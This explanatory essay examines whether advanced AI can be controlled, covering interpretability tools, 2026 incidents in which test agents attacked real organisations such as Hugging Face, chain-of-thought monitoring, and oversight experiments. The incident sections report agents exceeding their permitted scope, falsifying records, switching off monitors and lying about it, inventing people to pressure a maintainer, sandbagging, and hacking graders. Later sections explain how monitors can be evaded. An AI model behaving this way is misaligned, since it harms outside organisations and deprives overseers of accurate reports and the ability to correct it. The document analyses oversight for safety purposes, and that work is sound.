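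Steering can have side effects because models store concepts in overlapping patterns. If the second number in the example also helped to represent politeness, subtracting $d$ would change the model's politeness as well as its honesty. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, as people may under enough pressure. The investigator wasted time on these confessions, which is why honesty steering had the worst result in the table of tools. Removing patterns too heavily can also damage a model's abilities, as it did with Sonnet 4.5.

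Steering also doesn't change the weights, so whatever produced the behaviour is still there when the overseer stops steering. A permanent correction requires changing the weights, which overseers can do by removing a direction from them. Others had done this for refusals in the censored models, but those models then needed some further training to repair the damage. So far, the experiments have changed behaviours that researchers could describe in advance. They haven't shown that anyone can find an unknown aim in a model's activations and remove it without disturbing anything else.

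### Doubts at Google DeepMind

Some of the strongest doubts about these tools come from people who build them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. Simple probes did better, and the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods did about as well in several uses that had looked promising. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

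These results count against using sparse autoencoders as detectors, but they may still be useful for exploring. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for and having examples of it, whereas a sparse autoencoder can suggest an aim that nobody had thought of. It did so in half the investigations of the model that was biased against AI regulation, though outside tools found the same aim more often. An overseer looking for unknown aims needs leads as well as accurate classifications.

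Nanda is more doubtful still, and doesn't expect current research to produce highly reliable ways to check whether a superintelligent system is safe, "with interpretability or otherwise" (Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*). He still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one of several layers of defence, which might also include training a model to disclose more and setting traps designed to expose its aims. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he is now "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

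The usual reply is that only interpretability can solve this problem, because a sufficiently capable schemer would behave exactly like an honest model until it was too late. This is a good reason to want a reliable way to look inside a model, but it isn't evidence that anyone has one. Nanda thinks people who make this argument hold behavioral methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either, and he seems to be right for now.

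Overseers may also need to convince other people that a model is deceptive, and one commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that evidence from inside the model would persuade them. A company would be reluctant to withdraw a profitable model because of a probe result if the model had never visibly done anything wrong. Even the British blue team, which had no money at stake and every reason to be suspicious, discounted such evidence. Its probes strongly suggested that a model called Cedar was sandbagging, which it was, but the team gave more weight to Cedar's behaviour and wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

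## How well have AI agents been controlled in practice?

Quintin Pope, who thinks AIs are easier to control than people, wrote in 2023 that AIs were becoming more controllable as they grew. At the time, most people used AI as a chatbot. By 2026 developers were also running agents, sometimes in thousands of copies at once. Several developers disclosed that year that their agents had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests.

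### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent has to attack a practice program through one specified weakness. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It also gave records to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

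OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI's products give a model, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

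OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

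The agents ran code on 41 of the server processes behind Hugging Face's live service, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier:

- Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission.
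- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. It shut the service down, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
- By 8 July, agents were online and exchanging messages again.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI stopped it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. OpenAI began to investigate only after another alarm on 19 July. It stopped the test, and on 20 July it realised that its own agents were probably the attackers.

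OpenAI then searched its records for other incidents. By late September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, puts the cost of this review at $500,000 a day.

### Six runs in 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing company. Anthropic had also switched off the filters and monitoring it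 uses for the public, although the models kept their safety training.

The earliest incidents were in April, about three months before Anthropic found them. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked the same company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
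- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
- A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped of its own accord when it concluded that the company was real.

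### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Since both of Sol's actions came from a single run, the figures break down as follows:

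| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm and has found no real-world harm.

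Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine runs, or about one in five. One agent left public messages telling later agents how to reuse its accounts, and some of them did, so the nine failures were not all independent.

Anthropic's own review of the case, published on 23 October, found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began" (quoted in Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and that it was dealing with real developers did not reliably help. AISI could still stop Mythos 5 by switching it off.

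AISI later compared Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in a full simulation that put no real person or organisation at risk. It again switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol.

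### Wrong settings and wrong aims

If an agent's behaviour would have been acceptable had its beliefs about the test been true, that suggests a failure of configuration rather than a failure of aims. Most of Claude's behaviour was acceptable by that standard, because Anthropic had told it to break into a simulated network and it thought it was doing so. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for much of what happened, but Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation was suspiciously convenient, and Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that the company was real.

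According to Tom's Guide, Meta and Google also traced their own incidents to misconfigured tests. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the agents had instructions from ExploitGym to use only the specified weakness, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. Better barriers would have protected Hugging Face without changing what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

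AISI's case is harder to classify. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. In others, it misbehaved even though it had everything it needed. OpenAI notes in its account of the same tests that the prompt named several systems as off limits but didn't explain how agents could use the open internet. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

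OpenAI's training helped produce the aims behind the Hugging Face attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI later found that cheating and unauthorised probing of computer systems had increased during training runs that contributed to the prototype.

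These aims were fairly modest. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the tampering METR saw was meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But an agent that was only trying to pass a test could still do serious damage to a company unconnected to it.

### What the developers could do

An employer who discovered a plot among 700 employees could dismiss them and call the police. The developers had other options that no employer has:

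| Method | Use in 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages and reasoning | OpenAI, METR and Anthropic reconstructed what their agents had done | After the harm |
| Stopping every copy | AISI and OpenAI shut down the agents involved | Before any known harm at AISI, after it at OpenAI |
| Pausing training | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice | After the first harm, but before its next models were ready |
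| Retraining | OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they train models | After the harm |
| Withholding a model | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release |

Reading the agents' reasoning was very informative because, although they tried to falsify records of their actions, they seemed uninterested in disguising their thoughts. METR suspects this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the agents had little reason to learn to hide anything there.

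The investigation was also slow and expensive. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Its three investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI and left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although all the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

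OpenAI has since extended automatic monitoring of its agents' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI now knows what to look for, and in June its staff received an alarm but let the test continue.

Agents can also interfere with the monitors. On 3 October an OpenAI agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Another removed a monitor from a program it was moving, then told the user it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

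Stopping every copy was hard. OpenAI began shutdowns on 20 July, and by 23 July it believed it had stopped the prototype and closely related versions. But it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI could, however, lock away the weights so that no copy could run anywhere in the company, whereas a dismissed employee can go and work for someone else.

OpenAI had not retrained the prototype by the time of its August report. It planned instead to change later models, including by rewarding them for staying within limits. Those rewards will work only if the graders recognise misbehaviour. In one incident OpenAI disclosed in October, an agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after the site blocked it. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, the AI grading the task did not consistently flag this and marked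 some of the agent's answers as correct.

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and covered training to prepare models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It paused training again in late September after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

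On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. Of all these measures, this is the clearest case of a developer acting before harm, because customers never received the model. However, withholding a model from customers does not protect anyone from it during internal testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack began.

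### Comparing agents with employees

The available rates don't show whether AI agents misbehave more often than people do, and the rates for AI aren't even comparable with each other. Anthropic found a breach in one run in 23,501, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. If a run counted as a working day, an agent would misbehave once in 94 years at Anthropic's rate and once every two and a half weeks at AISI's. Both sets of tests involved Mythos 5, so much of the difference must come from the tasks, the settings and what each organisation counted.

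The figures for people measure something different, because they cover companies that commit fraud in a given year or employees whose frauds were discovered. Few of those employees had been told to attack a computer system, given an impossible task and freed from the usual safeguards. Agents' failures can also be less independent of one another than people's. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 700 attackers were only a few percent of them. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack.

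That is worrying because human plots often fail when someone refuses to join or reports the others. METR did find one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

Detection times are a little easier to compare. The typical employee fraud goes unnoticed for a year. OpenAI took about a week to connect the Hugging Face attack with its agents, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest breach. OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents by mid-October, according to Financiarul. Most happened in May or June and were identified or published months later. These delays are shorter than the typical delay for fraud, but an agent can do a great deal in a few hours.

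### Did larger models become easier to control?

Some evidence supports Pope. In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic also said in October that its newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to take such destructive actions. Anthropic says that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a simulation in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If Sol attempted the same number of tasks, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

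AISI's simulation seems to contradict this, since Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Astra's greater ability may partly explain the difference. It is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cyber capability, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). If both models had attempted an attack in 40 percent of runs, success rates of 73 percent for Astra and 16 percent for Sol would produce roughly the results AISI found. Astra would then be no more inclined to attack than Sol, but much more likely to succeed. A more capable model could therefore complete more attacks even if it attempted fewer.

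Size doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack either, since the prototype was about as large as Sol. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be more persistent. During a test in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. How developers train a model, including what they reward, seems to matter at least as much as its size.

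The evidence better supports Pope's view that the right prompt can control an AI. After the July attack, OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when given the instructions and surrounding software from its products. The result is preliminary and comes from the same kind of test that had gone wrong. It also suggests that OpenAI had an easy way to make the attack much less likely, but had left it out to see what its models could do.

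## Would the advantage last against an AI smarter than its overseers?

As long as people control the computers an AI runs on, they can record its activations and change its weights, however intelligent it is. But current methods of reading activations mostly find concepts that people already have, such as "spider" or "Spanish". A superhuman AI might plan with concepts that nobody has a word for.

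### Ideas no human has had

Chess is a good place to study this because computers have played it better than people for decades. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

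They treated a concept as a direction $v$ in the activations. To find one, they compared the activations $z^{+}$ along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with the activations $z^{-}$ along a weaker line, and solved

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z^{+}\geq v\cdot z^{-}.$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, so the method favours directions that involve few units. The team kept a concept only if another AI could learn it from examples and use it in new positions. The concept also had to be novel, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did. The novelty test removed 27 percent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test.

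Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

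These percentages come from only 12 or 16 puzzles per player at each stage, so the fourth player improved by just one puzzle. Together, the four players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Schut and colleagues don't describe a control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and they acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. Practice or luck may therefore explain some of the gain.

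The players' comments suggest that they understood some of what they saw. In one position AlphaZero prepared to push forward the pawns that sheltered its own king, which chess teachers usually advise against. A grandmaster called this "not natural" but could explain what it would achieve. That player had missed all four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards. On another concept, giving up material to gain space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson and missed it in a different puzzle afterwards.

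So people can learn at least some ideas that a superhuman system discovered first. But the researchers had thrown out the concepts that another AI couldn't learn, and the grandmasters they taught were among the best players in the world. Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move in more than half of the puzzles. AlphaZero also had no reason to hide its plans.

An overseer may not need to understand most of an AI's ideas, because they only have to tell apart the situations that call for different responses. For example, the owner of a vault doesn't have to follow a burglar's reasoning if he can check whether the vault is empty.

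### The diamond and the camera

The simplest way to find out would be to ask the AI. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why it is hard to train an AI to answer such questions honestly. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by controlling the machinery of a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the owners choose a plan whose predicted footage shows the diamond still in place.

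A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the AI may have to represent the picture and the theft, but the owners see only what looks like the diamond. The AI's knowledge of the theft is latent, meaning it affects the AI's predictions without appearing in anything the owners can see.

Suppose the owners want to learn what the AI knows, so they add a "reporter", a part of the AI that answers questions, and train it on cases where they know the answer. The reporter could score just as well by giving the answer that a person who watched the footage would believe.

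| What happens in the vault | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Reporter that predicts human belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves the camera alone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and covers the camera with a picture | No | Yes |

The owners can give correct answers for the first two cases, where both reporters are right. They can't for the last one, because the picture misleads them too. Training therefore doesn't favor the honest reporter.

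Training may even select the reporter that predicts the owners' beliefs over the honest one. If a hidden picture fooled the owners in 5 of 1,000 training cases, they would mark the honest reporter wrong five times and give the other a perfect score.

The owners could stage some thefts and train the reporter on those, since they would know what really happened. This should help with tricks they have thought of. But the reporter might only learn to predict what someone who knows those tricks would believe, and a superhuman AI could encounter or invent others.

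Overseers might detect the theft by reading the AI's activations, which contain its knowledge of the theft. But someone has to train a probe to read them, usually on statements that people have labelled true or false. If the AI represents both what is true and what people think is true, the probe could learn either. While the AI knows little that people don't, the two nearly always agree, so it makes little difference which one the probe learns. They differ more often as the AI's knowledge grows.

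The problem may still be solvable. Christiano argued in a talk that a solution would go much of the way towards making powerful AI safe to use, even if it worked only in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to explain it to a person. One such case is a model knowing that the diamond is gone. AlphaZero's preference for space over material is much harder to put into words.

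### A newer model that is harder to monitor

A method that works on one model may work less well on the next. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down anything incriminating and better at controlling what it wrote. Forkast, a news site, gives Astra a score of 60.9 percent for this kind of control, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. The change is bad for overseers because it gives the model more control over what they read, although Forkast describes it as an improvement.

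OpenAI's main evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the earlier finding that models can do short calculations without writing them down. But according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card also reports lower monitorability across most output lengths.

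OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags in the simulation. Astra could be both better aligned and less monitorable, but the fall in monitorability makes the improvement in alignment harder to confirm. If the flags had depended entirely on incriminating reasoning, and Astra wrote half as much of it, the number of flags would have halved without any change in behaviour. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's monitoring also covers agents' actions.

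Astra's design may make the problem worse in later models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes activations through the same layers several times, so a model can reason for longer before it has to write anything. A network that ran through its 100 layers three times could take 300 steps in a row before writing anything.

Several safety experts told Fortune that they were worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the design and take it further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki and several colleagues had already co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought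 monitoring valuable but "fragile".

Training against a monitor can also make the monitor less reliable, because a model may learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Researchers can still record Astra's activations, and OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. But it would lose the method that needs the least interpretation if it could no longer read the chain of thought, which investigators relied on heavily to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

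### A weak teacher and a strong pupil

People might not have to read a superhuman AI themselves if other AIs could do it for them. Belrose and Pope argue in "AI is easy to control" that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and that this could continue to very high levels of capability. Samin, who quotes the claim, expects AIs to be easy to shape only below a certain level of capability.

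Early experiments gave some support to the idea that an imperfect helper is useful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people consult an unreliable chatbot on difficult tasks. These people did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they had done without help.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more direct test, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a large model on labels produced by a smaller one, some of which were wrong. The large model often outperformed the smaller one, though it generally did worse than when trained on correct labels.

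The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the pupil recovers:

$$\frac{\text{pupil's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{score after training on correct labels}-\text{teacher's score}}.$$

For example, if the teacher scores 60 percent, the pupil scores 75 percent, and the same pupil trained on correct labels would score 90 percent, the pupil has recovered half the gap.

A pupil can surpass its teacher because it already knows a lot. A large model that has read millions of book reviews has learned to tell praise from criticism, so the teacher's labels mainly show it which of its abilities to use. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern, the pupil can learn the real distinction more easily than the mistakes. But if the teacher always mistakes sarcasm for praise, the pupil may learn to do the same. This is the diamond problem again, with a weaker AI in place of the owners.

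Later results are much higher. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on finding better methods. The copies recovered 97 percent of the gap in five days, compared with the 23 percent that human researchers had recovered in seven.

The agents also cheated. *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, a summary of the study, mentions one that guessed the most common answers to maths problems and another that probed the scoring server for the correct labels. Anthropic could measure its agents' progress because it had those labels. Nobody would have correct labels for questions that only a superhuman AI can answer, so nobody could calculate how much of the gap a method had recovered.

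### Guards and escape artists

In weak-to-strong experiments, the strong model isn't trying to deceive its teacher. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when it is. They made language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, under which a Guard with rating $E_G$ beats a Houdini with rating $E_H$ with probability

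$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini therefore wins one game in 11.

They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than its overseer's. With that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 10 times out of 11.

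| Game | What the Houdini has to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Avoid suspicion while secretly eliminating villagers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win over a judge while an opponent argues the other side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

A judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time in Debate, so its large lead over the other games is less impressive than it looks. All four estimates already allow for a chain of AIs in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Success falls further as the gap grows.

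More hopefully, Engels and colleagues also found that greater general ability improved the Guard's play more than the Houdini's in every game except Backdoor Code. Even there, stronger Houdinis were better at writing a fault that worked but no better at hiding it. The overseers did badly mainly because they were the weaker players.

Whether adding an AI in the middle helps depends on how well the overseer would do against an opponent of equal skill. The table below applies the Elo formula to a simple case in which the untrusted AI is 400 points stronger than the overseer and skill rises equally for both sides. The overseer can oversee the untrusted AI directly, or it can oversee an AI 200 points stronger than itself, which then oversees the untrusted AI.

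| Overseer's advantage against an equally able AI | Success when facing the stronger AI directly | Success with one AI in the middle |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 9% | 6% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% |

Both stages have to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. With a 400-point advantage, for example, each stage succeeds 76 percent of the time, so both succeed about 58 percent of the time. If the overseer has no advantage, the extra stage only adds another chance to fail.

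Belrose and Pope's claim therefore depends on overseers having a large advantage over AIs of their own level. Being able to inspect and change an AI's internals could provide that advantage. The Guards in these games judged only what the Houdinis wrote and did, without probes, steering or retraining, so the estimates don't show how far such tools would make up for a gap in ability. The games are also crude, because the Houdinis had been told to play a part and people could often have spotted the faults in the code.

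In some games, more intelligence eventually stops helping. Engels and colleagues included one in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 can always bring the total to 6, 11, 16 and then 21. A child who knows this and goes first would beat a superhuman AI every time. Some parts of oversight may be like that, such as using a simple program to check a mathematical proof, but resisting persuasion probably isn't.

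### AIs that repair other AIs

Another approach is to let AIs research how to align their successors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this for Anthropic's fellowship programme in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They asked agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

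Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the results, and the agents never saw the test questions. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents didn't know about. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

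The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, giving them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had tackled. On deception, the agents' method closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for people, according to Anthropic. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead may be luck.

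The repairs may have made the models worse at following instructions. Their scores for this skill fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, but the check for lost abilities would have missed any drop smaller than about 11 points.

In these tests a strong AI repaired much weaker ones, but Belrose and Pope's claim requires the reverse. Chen and colleagues therefore ran one test in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best retrained version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet's best method used only about 2,400 training examples.

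This is the most direct evidence so far that one generation of AI can help align the next. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capability index, and the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training. Sonnet also spent those 60 hours improving the score on the same audit that was used for the final result, so that result may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

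Monitors flagged 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 methods in the main study as cheating. In most cases an agent had run the same method again hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the winning methods involved cheating. But the reviewers were copies of the same model as the agents, so they may have had some of the same blind spots, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. In separate research, Anthropic found that teams of agents can be more effective than single agents but less aligned.

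These agents can only work on faults that somebody knows how to measure. There would be no benchmark for an aim that first appears in a more capable model, so the agents would have no score to improve.

### Aligned or merely contained

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a more basic objection in a comment on Byrnes's reply to "AI is easy to control". He accepted that the process could continue if each generation made sure the next was aligned. But he argued that developers might fall short of that and have only enough monitoring and other safeguards to get useful work out of an AI they could not otherwise trust.

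That wouldn't be enough to pass control on. A bank could safely employ a convicted safe-breaker to count coins under a camera, but it would be unwise to let him design the next vault. In Greenblatt's example, every AI smarter than people is secretly hostile. Each one works well when people can check its work and betrays them when a task is too hard to check. Designing controls for a still more capable AI could easily be such a task. If the AI left a weakness in the design, its overseers would have to find it in work they didn't fully understand.

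Sam Marks agreed and thought this was probably his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope. He wanted an argument that alignment would pass from one generation to the next, not just a feeling that repeated trial and error should work.

Greenblatt still thinks containment is very useful, because contained AIs could speed up safety research. People can use an untrusted AI's proof if a simple program can check it, and they can test a training method it proposes on models they understand. The AI could even suggest improvements to its own containment. But people can rely on such help only as far as they, or AIs they have good reason to trust, can check it.

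Developers can't yet reliably tell whether a model is aligned or only appears to be. Anthropic admitted, after its models broke into real organisations' computers, that its pre-release audits had not revealed such serious misalignment. It has since added tests, including a badly configured security exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. It also found that biased reasoning had decreased over successive releases. Later models may therefore be better aligned, but in a chain of AIs, developers need to know that a model is trustworthy before they rely on it to oversee another.

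One reply is that a new model spends most of its training less capable than the AI overseeing it. The overseer could give the model good aims early, while it can still follow what the model is doing, and later training might only have to preserve them. A weak overseer would then not have to give aims to a much stronger agent all at once. But later training can change a model's aims, as it seems to have done with the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

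Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that AIs working on alignment would have to compete with equally fast AIs building more capable systems. Greenblatt replied that the alignment AIs could still win if finding a reliable way to align AIs takes less work than building one that nobody can control, but nobody knows whether it does. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because some of the most important faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

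## Does control have to be permanent?

When Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of a slightly more capable model, it completed a single step in a chain of AIs. The pessimists' argument is that nobody can control a superhuman AI "for good", and a chain that lasts for good has no final step. Even a small risk at each step adds up. If the chance of losing control in any year is $p$, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ years is

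$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Chance of failure each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A yearly risk of 1 percent therefore gives about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in a century, and a risk of 0.1 percent gives about 10 percent. Overseers who wanted a 99 percent chance of a century without a failure would have to keep the yearly risk to about 0.01 percent.

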